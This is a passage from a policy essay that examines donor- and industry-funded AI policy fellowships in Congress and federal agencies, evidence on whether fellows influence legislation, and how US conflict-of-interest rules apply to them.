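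The case of Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, is less clear. While his office hosted a Horizon fellow, it drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Republicans who want to be tough on China had their own reasons to support it, so a fellow who favoured the bill may have had little persuading to do.

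Horizon had by then placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the newspaper's count. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation.

This charge, in a modest form, is the best supported of the three. Open Philanthropy wanted Washington to pay more attention to catastrophic risk, and it funded a programme likely to attract people who agreed. The evidence does not show that fellows took instructions or all thought alike. Horizon's usual defence, that the host directs the work, is only a partial answer, because a donor can gain influence by helping like-minded people into government without directing them.

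### How much was secret?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics for many years, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group using a seemingly separate foundation to supply foreign policy experts to Congress. Venkatasubramanian likewise called the arrangement "all kind of hidden".

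"Covertly" is the wrong word for how Open Philanthropy paid these fellows, because most of the information was on the internet. Politico learned about the fellow from OpenAI through his biography on Horizon's website. Open Philanthropy also had a public page that named fellows and said where they worked. One entry listed Joseph Keller at the Brookings Institution and gave his previous job, in government relations at the American Psychological Association.

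The amounts were harder to find out. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant, because the number was still changing. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon has also received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy people in technology. Such a foundation can make a grant under its own name, so outsiders may never learn whose money it was. Senators' offices have to report who pays a fellow, but a form that names Horizon does not show who funds Horizon. Skaggs wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", and on this point he was right that disclosure was incomplete.

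The clearest attempt at secrecy in Politico's article was by Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND rather than a fellow. In April 2023 he emailed several people a detailed proposal for licensing AI companies. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not final and said its donors had no influence on its recommendations. Even so, aides were reading a plan to regulate an industry while the public could not see or criticise the plan. The same complaint would apply to a draft bill from a company's lobbyist.

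### The AAAS fellows and company money

When Zwetsloot and Levine defended Horizon in October 2023, both pointed out that AAAS, the scientific society, also funded fellows in Congress. The comparison became less helpful to them in December, when Politico reported that AI companies were helping to pay for a special group of AAAS fellows. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* sets out the main findings.

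AAAS sent six people to Senate offices to work on AI until the end of August 2024. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 per cent of the funding, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Google and OpenAI had never before funded a technology programme at AAAS. Its similar programmes relied mainly on the federal government and scientific foundations.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. He put it to Sudip Parikh, the chief executive of AAAS, over dinner in July 2023. On 21 July, AAAS emailed a call for applicants with a two-week deadline and a start date of 1 September. The email, which Ahearn (2023) passed on to fellow anthropologists in *Apply by 8/5 or Nominate*, promises Congress "knowledge, experience and guidance" and does not name a funder.

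Mundie said the plan was his own and he had not discussed it with any company he worked for. He had told friends about it, and they decided for themselves whether to give. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked, though it acknowledged that the mix of funders was unusual. Google, IBM and OpenAI said they wanted to help Congress understand and regulate the technology. Stretton objected again, saying that companies should not in effect be paying congressional staff.

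His objection is stronger here than against Horizon. Moskovitz's possible gain was indirect, through his philanthropy's link to Horizon and one of his investments, whereas almost any serious AI law would affect these five companies' own sales. All five might prefer a lighter law to a heavier one, even though they compete with one another and a rule on chip exports would matter far more to Nvidia than to OpenAI. AAAS's control over selection is some protection, and so is the 65 per cent of the budget that came from elsewhere.

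The charge of spreading particular beliefs about AI is weaker against AAAS, which has run fellowships across every branch of science for 50 years and has no known doctrine about AI catastrophe. AAAS was also more open about its funding. It disclosed the companies' share of the budget, while Horizon would not disclose Open Philanthropy's. But applicants who read only the email would not have known that OpenAI was helping to pay the fellows.

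Companies can reach aides without paying their salaries. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. They met executives and lobbyists from companies such as Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung that wanted Congress to block state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. An office that replaced its fellow with a permanent employee would settle the question of who pays the salary, but it would still have to check who funds the employee's travel.

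### Cruz's letters and Buchanan's salary

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made a similar charge about the executive branch. He wrote to several federal agencies about AI staff on IPA assignments, which are temporary postings from universities and nonprofits. In passages the Washington Examiner quotes, he described "reasonable concerns" that these people were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration "from the inside" to hold back competitors, and he named Moskovitz.

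Cruz's first point is a fair question for an agency to answer. His second needs evidence that a company wanted something, that a person on assignment pushed for it, and that the government would not have done it otherwise, but the quoted passages contain no such evidence. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic does not make his grants lobbying by the company.

The newspaper's April 2026 account of Ben Buchanan describes one such assignment. Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET at Georgetown, held senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he hired Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic around the time the two men entered government.

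Government records that the newspaper obtained show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work in the White House. This rules out the simplest version of the charge, that a donor was paying an official's wages, but Buchanan had still come from a centre that depended on that donor.

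While working in the White House, Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic sent the Trump administration a letter urging it to keep such controls, and the administration later rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports. The Washington Examiner presents this as people with links to technology interests pursuing those interests' goals. But Anthropic sent its letter after Buchanan had done the work, and many people with no connection to the company also wanted to keep the chips from China. The newspaper concedes that CSET and its donors were not necessarily dictating his opinions.

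Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. The records do support the smaller criticism that Matheny filled an influential post with someone from the centre he had founded. Officials who recruit from their own circle can miss people who would have challenged them.

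### The campaign against effective altruism in 2026

By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other leaders of AI companies had just called for slower development. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department responded by posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that groups with ties to the movement formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would handicap the United States. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Yáñez-Richards of the news agency EFE reports that the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir compared the obsession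 with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

A memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House in the week of 21 September. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), though news reports have called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. Under the label "The Anthropic knot", the memo lists personal ties around the company, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to the former head of a philanthropy that funds AI safety.

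Politico had reported the same marriage three years earlier, in 2023, when critics cited it as a sign that money might be influencing policy. The memo's author instead used it to link Anthropic to what they portrayed as a fringe movement. The connection is now closer because Karnofsky works at Anthropic. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists.

The campaign could affect who gets government jobs. Collin Burns had already lost the top post at CAISI in April after the White House noticed that he came from Anthropic. Curi and Caputo report that Trump's allies also think Anthropic employs too many liberals from the Biden years. An official who takes the memo seriously might hold a Horizon fellowship against a job applicant because Moskovitz and Tuna's money helped fund it.

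No action against Horizon, other fellowship programmes or their alumni has come to light since the memo. Agence France-Presse's 9 November report on the dispute, carried by Khaleej Times as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), mentions none. However, an agency that stopped interviewing Horizon's fellows would have no reason to announce it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Agence France-Presse that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and that global health had for years received much more of the movement's money. If so, an employer can infer rather little about a person's views on AI from their link to effective altruism.

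### What critics on the left and right want

Conservative outlets took up Politico's findings soon after they appeared, but blamed a different culprit. The Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing billionaire-backed". *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, published in the Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, later accused effective altruism of steering students into jobs at "government AI watchdogs". Venkatasubramanian had also complained that effective altruists were reaching students before their views had settled. Paid campus organisers are evidence of how the movement recruits, but not of what its graduates do in government.

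Both sides also worry about large companies. Raji thought that licensing would entrench the market leaders, and Cruz accused AI companies of pursuing an "anti-competitive agenda". They would probably disagree about a bill that made companies test hiring software for racial bias. Raji and Venkatasubramanian want Congress to deal with such present harms and fear that attention to catastrophic risks is crowding them out. Sacks objects to the tougher regulation that AI safety groups want. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics of the campaign think it distracts from growing public concern about AI.

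No single reform would therefore satisfy everyone who objects to these fellowships. Horizon could meet Skaggs's complaint by publishing the name of every donor and the size of every gift. Refusing money from anyone with a stake in an AI company would go a long way towards meeting Stretton's. Raji would still want fellows who know about discrimination and privacy, and funding to pay them. Sacks would probably object to any fellow who favoured stricter rules, regardless of who paid the salary.

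## What is known about the effect on policy

There is little evidence that fellows change what government does, although both critics who say that donors steer AI policy through fellows and supporters who say that fellows improve it assume that they do. A fellow's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the fellow. Nobody can observe the latter, but researchers can estimate it by comparing similar offices with and without a fellow. Most published figures on fellowships involve no such comparison and count something easier, usually the jobs that fellows take afterwards.

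### Careers after the fellowship

TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them had later joined congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). That is 27 per cent, well below the two-thirds that Travis Moore gives for public service and nonprofits combined. The 35 seem to include everyone who ever joined, so fewer may work in Congress today.

Five of the 35 came from the 2025 class of 14, and TechCongress lists their new duties. Connor Sandagata's work for Senator Cynthia Lummis includes AI and export controls. Ilona Bodnar covers AI and quantum computing for the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Joshua Chavez works on defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade for Representative John McGuire, and AI is not among his listed duties. Dhruv Kathuria joined the office of Representative Jan Schakowsky, who did not run again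 in 2026, so he will need a new employer in January.

Horizon's figures are higher. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, found that Horizon had placed all of its fellows, then just over 50 people, and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's own more recent figure for retention is over 90 per cent, and some decline is natural as the early fellows get further into their careers. Both figures count jobs at think tanks as well as in government.

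Several current and former fellows told Founders Pledge in interviews that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. But people who enjoyed a fellowship may give it too much credit, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. It still recommended Horizon to donors.

These programmes also choose people who are likely to stay. Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon has to select for people willing to live on public-sector salaries in the long run. Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress wants to know what drives applicants to work in Congress and how they would use the year to advance their careers. This is sensible, but it makes the retention figures hard to interpret. For example, if 90 of 100 fellows stayed in policy but 70 of them would have found policy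 jobs anyway, the programme would have added only 20 people.

Neither programme's published retention figures compare fellows with the obvious comparison group, the finalists who narrowly missed a place. If 85 per cent of those finalists also ended up in policy, the fellowship would have changed few careers, though it might still have made the fellows better at their jobs.

Even complete data on former fellows' careers would reveal little about their effect on policy. One fellow could advise a senator on AI for ten years and lose every argument, while another could fix an important clause and then return to Microsoft. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* follows people placed in health organisations by a national scheme in Canada. Of the 87 alumni whose jobs could be traced, 37 per cent worked in universities and 29 per cent in the public sector. Counting only government jobs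 as successes would leave out the academics, some of whom may still do research that hospitals and ministries use.

### AI bills and hearings that fellows worked on

Most records that connect fellows to a particular bill or hearing come from the fellowship programmes, and describe the fellow's part briefly. TechCongress' *Our impact*, for example, lists helping to organise Sam Altman's Senate hearing of May 2023. The table gives the three clearest AI cases. The last column is a judgement based on the type of work, because none of these records describes what anyone did with the fellow's advice.

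| Work | Fellow's recorded part | What became of it | Likely use of the fellow's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Wyden's work on algorithmic accountability | B Cavello, a 2021 fellow, supported it | Wyden introduced a bill in 2022; Congress did not pass it | Instrumental, if the advice changed the text |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023 | A fellow supported Sen. Thune's work on it | A committee approved it in 2024; the Senate never voted on it | Instrumental, if the advice changed the text |
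| Senate hearing with Sam Altman | A fellow helped to organise it | Altman called for licensing; Congress has not adopted it | Conceptual for some senators, symbolic for others |

Cavello's case is the most informative. Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required large companies to assess automated systems that affect decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and to report to the Federal Trade Commission. TechCongress had Cavello present this work on the bill to its 2026 fellows as a case study, so it evidently considers the contribution substantial. But the idea was not Cavello's, because Wyden had introduced an earlier version in 2019, two years before Cavello arrived. The 2022 bill was longer and much more precise about what an assessment must contain. A technologist may well have helped make it more precise, though Wyden's office also had permanent staff who knew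 the subject.

Helping to organise a hearing could mean suggesting witnesses, writing the senators' questions or booking the room. Only the first two need technical knowledge. Altman's testimony got enormous publicity and probably changed how some senators thought about AI, but as head of the company that made ChatGPT, he would have attracted attention whoever organised the hearing.

Stanford University's fellowships are for students and last a summer. According to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy*, one group's projects included helping to finalise a bill on how the federal government buys and uses AI. The word "finalise" suggests that others had already made the main choices, though late changes to definitions can matter a lot.

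TechCongress says fellows also contributed to the National Secure Data Service Act, which Congress passed in 2022 as part of the CHIPS and Science Act. The service, set up as a demonstration project, would let federal agencies share data while protecting privacy, but this helps AI policy only indirectly.

TechCongress makes its boldest claim about a law unrelated to AI. It credits fellows with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, which restricts imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The House passed a version of the bill by 428 votes to 1. A fellow may have improved the text or helped it move sooner, but a bill with that much support would very probably have passed without a fellow's help.

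Fellows find it hard to know what difference they made. Julie Lin, a former Microsoft hardware engineer who was a fellow in 2022, told TechCongress that she missed the measurements engineers rely on and wondered how to tell whether she was having any impact. She also found that a bill could suddenly gain momentum for reasons even people inside Congress did not understand. She and another former fellow are building a tool to map the influences on a bill.

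### Evaluations of fellowships

The most detailed study of technology fellows in Congress is *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), a consultant's evaluation for TechCongress. Shorr interviewed ten fellows from the first three classes and seven of their supervisors (four Democrats and three Republicans), and asked the fellows which methods they had used to influence policy.

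Seven fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings, and five had taken part in meetings with visitors to the office. Only two mentioned bills, and one mentioned amendments. Judging fellows by the laws they change will therefore miss most of what they do. One fellow called other offices to talk them out of technology proposals the fellow thought were misguided. This sometimes worked, but an evaluator would find no record of a bill that was never introduced.

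Shorr did find one clear instrumental use. In the first month of a placement, a fellow noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Fellows and supervisors also agreed that technologists were especially useful in private meetings, where they could tell when a company's account of its technology did not make sense. This supports the argument that a technologist at a meeting can question claims as they are made, although the evidence comes from people who attended.

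One of the fellows with the most policy experience disagreed with the usual explanation for fellows' success and attributed it to being "an activist more than a technologist", because breaking a problem into practical steps mattered more than deep technical knowledge. If that is right, the office might have gained as much from a capable campaigner. Another fellow, who had clashed with two others over an issue he knew well, warned against overconfidence outside one's own field. An encryption expert who gives opinions on AI testing could do harm, since colleagues may not realise that the subject is outside the expert's field.

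Shorr says that he did not focus on "judging performance or probing for weakness", and he put some suggestions about how TechCongress operates in a separate confidential report. His sources also had reasons to give favorable accounts, since the supervisors had received free help and five of the ten fellows were still in their placements. He had no comparison group. Seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow were based on the member's committee assignments, so these offices already had a lot of technology policy to deal with and would probably have done more on it than other offices even without a fellow.

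Older and larger schemes have more alumni, but the evidence of their effect on policy is not much better. *From Bench to Bureaucracy*, an account by an Australian who moved from research into the health department, reports that AAAS had trained more than 3,400 scientists and engineers since 1973. Australia copied the AAAS model in 2018 as a three-year pilot and then made it permanent, which suggests that officials valued the fellows. In *Engaging Scientists in Science Policy*, two Canadian fellows describe scanning new evidence for their country's public health agency and contributing to briefs and slides, but their account cannot show whether this work changed any of the agency's decisions.

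*A modified action framework to develop and evaluate academic-policy engagement interventions* (Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver, 2024) distinguishes an organisation's capacity to use research from its use of research, and both from any effect on policy. Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver drew on their evaluation of an English programme that included fellowships between universities and government. A fellow who teaches colleagues what a benchmark measures has raised the office's capacity, but the office may not use that knowledge for years, if at all.

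In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (2022), Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues found 513 organisations around the world running 1,923 activities to bring researchers and policymakers together, including fellowships, training, events and networks. Only about 6 per cent had a public evaluation. They criticised organisations for starting new schemes without learning from old ones. The schemes may still work, but a donor choosing between funding fellows and funding briefing papers will find little evidence to guide the choice.

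### Experiments on giving officials information

There is better evidence on instrumental use, where information changes what officials do. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers, a cheap policy that raises the share of people who pay on time. Learning about the research made a municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, a large effect for one meeting. Because the invitations were random, the difference cannot be explained simply by some mayors being keener than others.

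The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran an experiment in an American state legislature for *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). Legislators received briefings on randomly chosen bills, and a briefing made them more likely to co-sponsor the bill. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), also by Zelizer, found that the positions of briefed legislators influenced some of their colleagues, so an adviser to one member might also affect others. However, co-sponsoring a bill commits a legislator to very little, and most bills with co-sponsors never pass.

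The experiment most similar to a fellowship took place in the US Congress and concerned policy on children and families. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, randomly assigned some congressional offices to a programme that put them in touch with researchers who could answer their questions. Those offices later rated research as more valuable for understanding issues than the other offices did, which is a conceptual effect. The bills they introduced also referred to research more. This is imperfect evidence that research shaped the bills, because a sponsor can add a reference after settling every important point.

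Like a colleague, a briefing gives an official information they might not have looked for, from somebody who can answer questions. But the Brazilian mayors learned about one simple policy that had good evidence behind it and that they could adopt without persuading a legislature. Nobody has comparable evidence that a particular AI test prevents catastrophes, and a member of the House who learns of a good clause still needs hundreds of other members to vote for it.

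A fellow could have a larger effect than a briefing because the fellow stays in the office. The effect could also be smaller, because the researchers in these experiments chose a topic on which they had something useful to say, while a fellow works on whatever the office assigns. The experiments make it more plausible that a well-informed fellow affects policy, but they do not show by how much. They could also support the case for briefings, which cost far less than a year's salary.

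### Do funded fellows shift attention between AI risks?

Critics of Horizon fear that its fellows draw Congress's attention away from present harms and towards catastrophic risks. A proper test would compare how offices' work changed after they hosted a fellow with how it changed at offices that wanted a fellow but did not get one. No such study has appeared, though there is some evidence on the content of policy documents and on public opinion.

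Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents on AI, including laws and proposals, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it set out measures in some detail. The table shows seven of the risks, and one document can mention several.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
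|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

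Catastrophic risk has not taken over federal AI policy. Privacy and fraud, which already affect many people, appear more often than dangerous capabilities. The risk most closely associated with effective altruism, that an AI system will pursue goals of its own, appears in only one document in 18. However, dangerous capabilities appear more often than discrimination, roughly as Deborah Raji feared.

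National security is a more likely reason for that than fellowships. Hung and colleagues found that 415 of the documents mention national security, and Congress would worry about AI-assisted weapons even without Horizon. The collection also begins two years before Horizon was founded, and the totals do not separate earlier documents from later ones or identify offices with fellows. The totals leave out general laws that apply to AI, such as those against discrimination in hiring and lending, so people may have legal protection even where the number of mentions is small.

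Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified the documents after the researchers had compared several models with human reviewers on only six of them. The counts are reliable enough to show that the documents mention privacy far more often than they mention AI with its own goals, but probably not to establish a difference as small as 38 documents versus 36.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested a related claim on the public through three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were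 and how much they would matter.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and every group rated those harms as more likely than a catastrophe. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm.

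In one contrary result from the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

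These experiments are weak evidence about Congress. Survey respondents can rate every risk highly, but a committee that holds a hearing on bioweapons uses a morning it could have spent on biased hiring software. Suresh Venkatasubramanian raised this concern when he said Congress would focus on AI only once. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions redirect their funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

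At least one legislative body has heard warnings about catastrophic AI risk and still focused on nearer problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that in early 2024 a House of Lords committee found fears about human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee listed cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term risks, and accepted that catastrophe was possible but less likely. The British government had just hosted a summit and set up an institute largely because of catastrophic risk, but this evidently did not draw the committee's attention away from other risks.

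The subjects fellows work on are also mixed. Cavello's subject, the effects of automated decisions on people's jobs and loans, is the sort of present harm that critics want Congress to address. The subjects that Zwetsloot listed for The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 included technology infrastructure in Africa and checking AI tools for fairness. According to Khan, TechCongress's new focus areas are climate and energy, government innovation, and science and research. Horizon's donors could still have shifted some attention to catastrophic risk by adding people who care about it to offices that would otherwise have had nobody. If those offices then did more on catastrophic risk and no less on anything else, critics would have much less reason to object.

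### A worked example

A small calculation shows why a fellow's effect is hard to detect even when it is real. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a bill has a faulty clause on AI testing, and that the office has a 20 per cent chance of fixing it without help. A fellow raises this to 30 per cent. The bill has a 5 per cent chance of passing, whether or not anyone fixes the clause. The gain in the chance of a law with a sound clause is then:

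(0.30 − 0.20) × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points.

That is one chance in 200. The calculation assumes that nobody else would have taken the post. If the office would have found another expert, the fellow deserves credit only for the difference between their contributions.

| Without this fellow | Chance of a fix without this fellow | Gain from this fellow |
|---|---|---|
| The post stays empty | 20% | 0.5 percentage points |
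| A slightly weaker expert fills it | 27% | 0.15 percentage points |
| An equally good expert fills it | 30% | None |
| A better expert fills it | 33% | A loss of 0.15 percentage points |

A placement programme and an individual fellow should measure their effect against different alternatives. Someone deciding whether to accept a place at Horizon should ask who would get it instead, and for a popular programme that may be someone nearly as good. A donor deciding whether to fund Horizon should ask whether the office would have had any expert at all without the programme. The same work could therefore be worth 0.15 points as a career choice and 0.5 points as a use of the donor's money.

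The 5 per cent chance of passage also leaves out what happens after a bill fails. Sponsors often reintroduce failed bills, and other legislators copy their wording. If the clause then has a 10 per cent chance of being reused in a later law, the fellow's fix is worth another 0.95 percentage points (0.10 × 0.95 × 0.10), nearly twice the original gain. A fellow who improves the FRONTIER Act shortly before it lapses may therefore do more useful work than the bill's chance of passing suggests.

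A mid-level Horizon fellow costs about $150,000, so raising a sound clause's chance of becoming law by 0.5 percentage points works out to about $30 million per clause enacted. But a fellow does many other things in a year, and a single clause on testing could affect every large AI developer. Anyone defending the expense has to justify it by the whole year's work, including the letters, the meetings and the bad ideas that were not adopted.

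If a fellow raised the clause's success rate from 20 per cent to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 290 offices with a fellow and 290 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Congress has 535 members, and TechCongress has placed about 140 fellows in its history. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in enacted laws from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, researchers would need more than 7,700 bills in each group.

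Questions at hearings would be easier to study. A fellow who prepared a member for Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony told Shorr that most of the questioning was weak because Congress lacked technical staff. Experts could grade the questions from such hearings without knowing which offices had a technologist, then compare each office's scores with its scores from earlier years. Every big hearing includes dozens of questions, and the transcripts are public.

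## What conflict-of-interest rules cover and miss

Conflict-of-interest rules don't require proof that a fellow or former company researcher changed a decision, which is usually impossible to get. They keep officials out of matters in which they have a stake, regardless of what they would have decided. The main American rule, 18 U.S.C. 208 (section 208), is a criminal law that applies to the executive branch and covers only financial interests. It therefore doesn't address the complaint that donors help people who share their beliefs get into government.

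### Section 208

Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, officials commit an offence if they take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know that any of the following has a financial interest:

- the official, or the official's spouse or minor child;
- a general partner of the official;
- an organisation that the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee;
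- anyone with whom the official is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about a future job.

Giving advice counts as taking part, and so does investigating, so the law reaches a junior tester as well as the director who signs the report. Supervising someone else's work on the matter also counts, according to the regulations cited in CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026). (CREW is a watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington.)

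A "particular matter" can be a contract, a test of one company's model, or a policy with a narrow target. Commerce Department guidance (2026) gives the example of a policy that affects only aircraft manufacturers. A testing rule for the few companies that train the most advanced AI models would presumably qualify too, while a strategy for AI across the whole economy would not. The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest, which requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss of any size.

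Officials with a conflict have four main ways to resolve it.

| Method | How it works | Difficulty for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Officials may ignore small holdings, such as up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies involved in a matter | Does not cover shares in a private company |
| Recusal | The official takes no part and a colleague does the work | Fails if the matter is central to the job |
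| Divestment | The official sells the shares, and can often postpone the tax on any gain | Private companies often restrict sales |
| Waiver | The official's appointing authority decides in writing, beforehand, that the interest is too small to affect the official's integrity | Hard to justify for a large holding |

Federal law does not generally require people to sell their shares when they enter government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* explains. An agency can order a sale, however, when recusal would not work. According to *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, archived federal ethics guidance, recusal fails when nobody else can readily do the work or when that work is critical to the official's duties.

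Prosecutions are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from the federal enforcement tracker TRAC, showed two for the 2026 fiscal year when last updated in August. The law therefore depends mostly on officials disclosing their interests and on ethics officers giving good advice.

### An agency fellow with a donor-funded employer

Suppose a nonprofit sends a fellow to CAISI on an IPA assignment, and a donor with $500 million of shares in an AI company provides a third of the nonprofit's budget. The fellow helps decide how thoroughly CAISI should test that company's next model.

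Section 208 applies to the fellow because the IPA treats people on assignment as federal employees for this purpose. The nonprofit's financial interests also count under it, because the fellow still works for the nonprofit. The fellow could not help assess a grant application from the nonprofit to CAISI, and would have to stay out of the test if the nonprofit owned shares in the AI company.

The donor, however, is not on the section 208 list. A good test result might raise the value of the donor's shares by 2 per cent, or $10 million. The donor could give some of that gain to the nonprofit or to a hospital, or keep it. The effect on the nonprofit is therefore too speculative to be direct and predictable, so the fellow can lawfully work on the test.

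The position would change if the donor gave the shares to the nonprofit. Dustin Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025, the Washington Examiner reported, but the charity does not employ Horizon's fellows. If the charity employed someone and lent them to an agency, that person would have to stay out of matters directly affecting Anthropic for as long as the charity held the shares.

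A separate regulation on impartiality could fill some of this gap. Under it, officials should consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality, and an agency can keep someone off a matter even when section 208 does not apply. But this works only if the fellow or an ethics officer knows what the donor owns and thinks it worth raising.

### The same fellow in a senator's office

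Section 208 does not cover congressional staff, so the fellow would not violate it by helping a senator draft a law on testing while personally owning $1 million of shares in an AI developer. Insider trading law would still forbid the fellow from trading on confidential information learned on the job.

Rule 37 of the Senate's code of conduct, which also binds longer-serving full-time fellows, bars staff from using their position to help pass legislation whose principal purpose is to benefit only themselves, their immediate family, or a narrow class they belong to. A bill on catastrophic risk has another purpose, so a fellow could work on it even if it raised the value of their shares. Fellows on committees may face a stricter rule. Committee staff who earn more than $25,000 a year must sell substantial holdings that their committee's work could directly affect, unless the ethics committee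 lets them keep the holdings.

House fellows may not perform duties that benefit their sponsor, but this rule does little to limit work on AI if the sponsor is Horizon, which sells nothing that an AI bill would regulate. The House also forbids giving special interests an undue advantage. The ethics committee still lets a drug company pay its own scientist to work as a fellow, and that connection is much more direct than the one between a fellow and a Horizon donor who owns AI shares. A critic could nonetheless argue that such a donor gains an undue advantage.

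The main rules in both branches do not cover the donor's shares, so they do not forbid what Tim Stretton of POGO called a conflict of interest.

### A company researcher who joins CAISI

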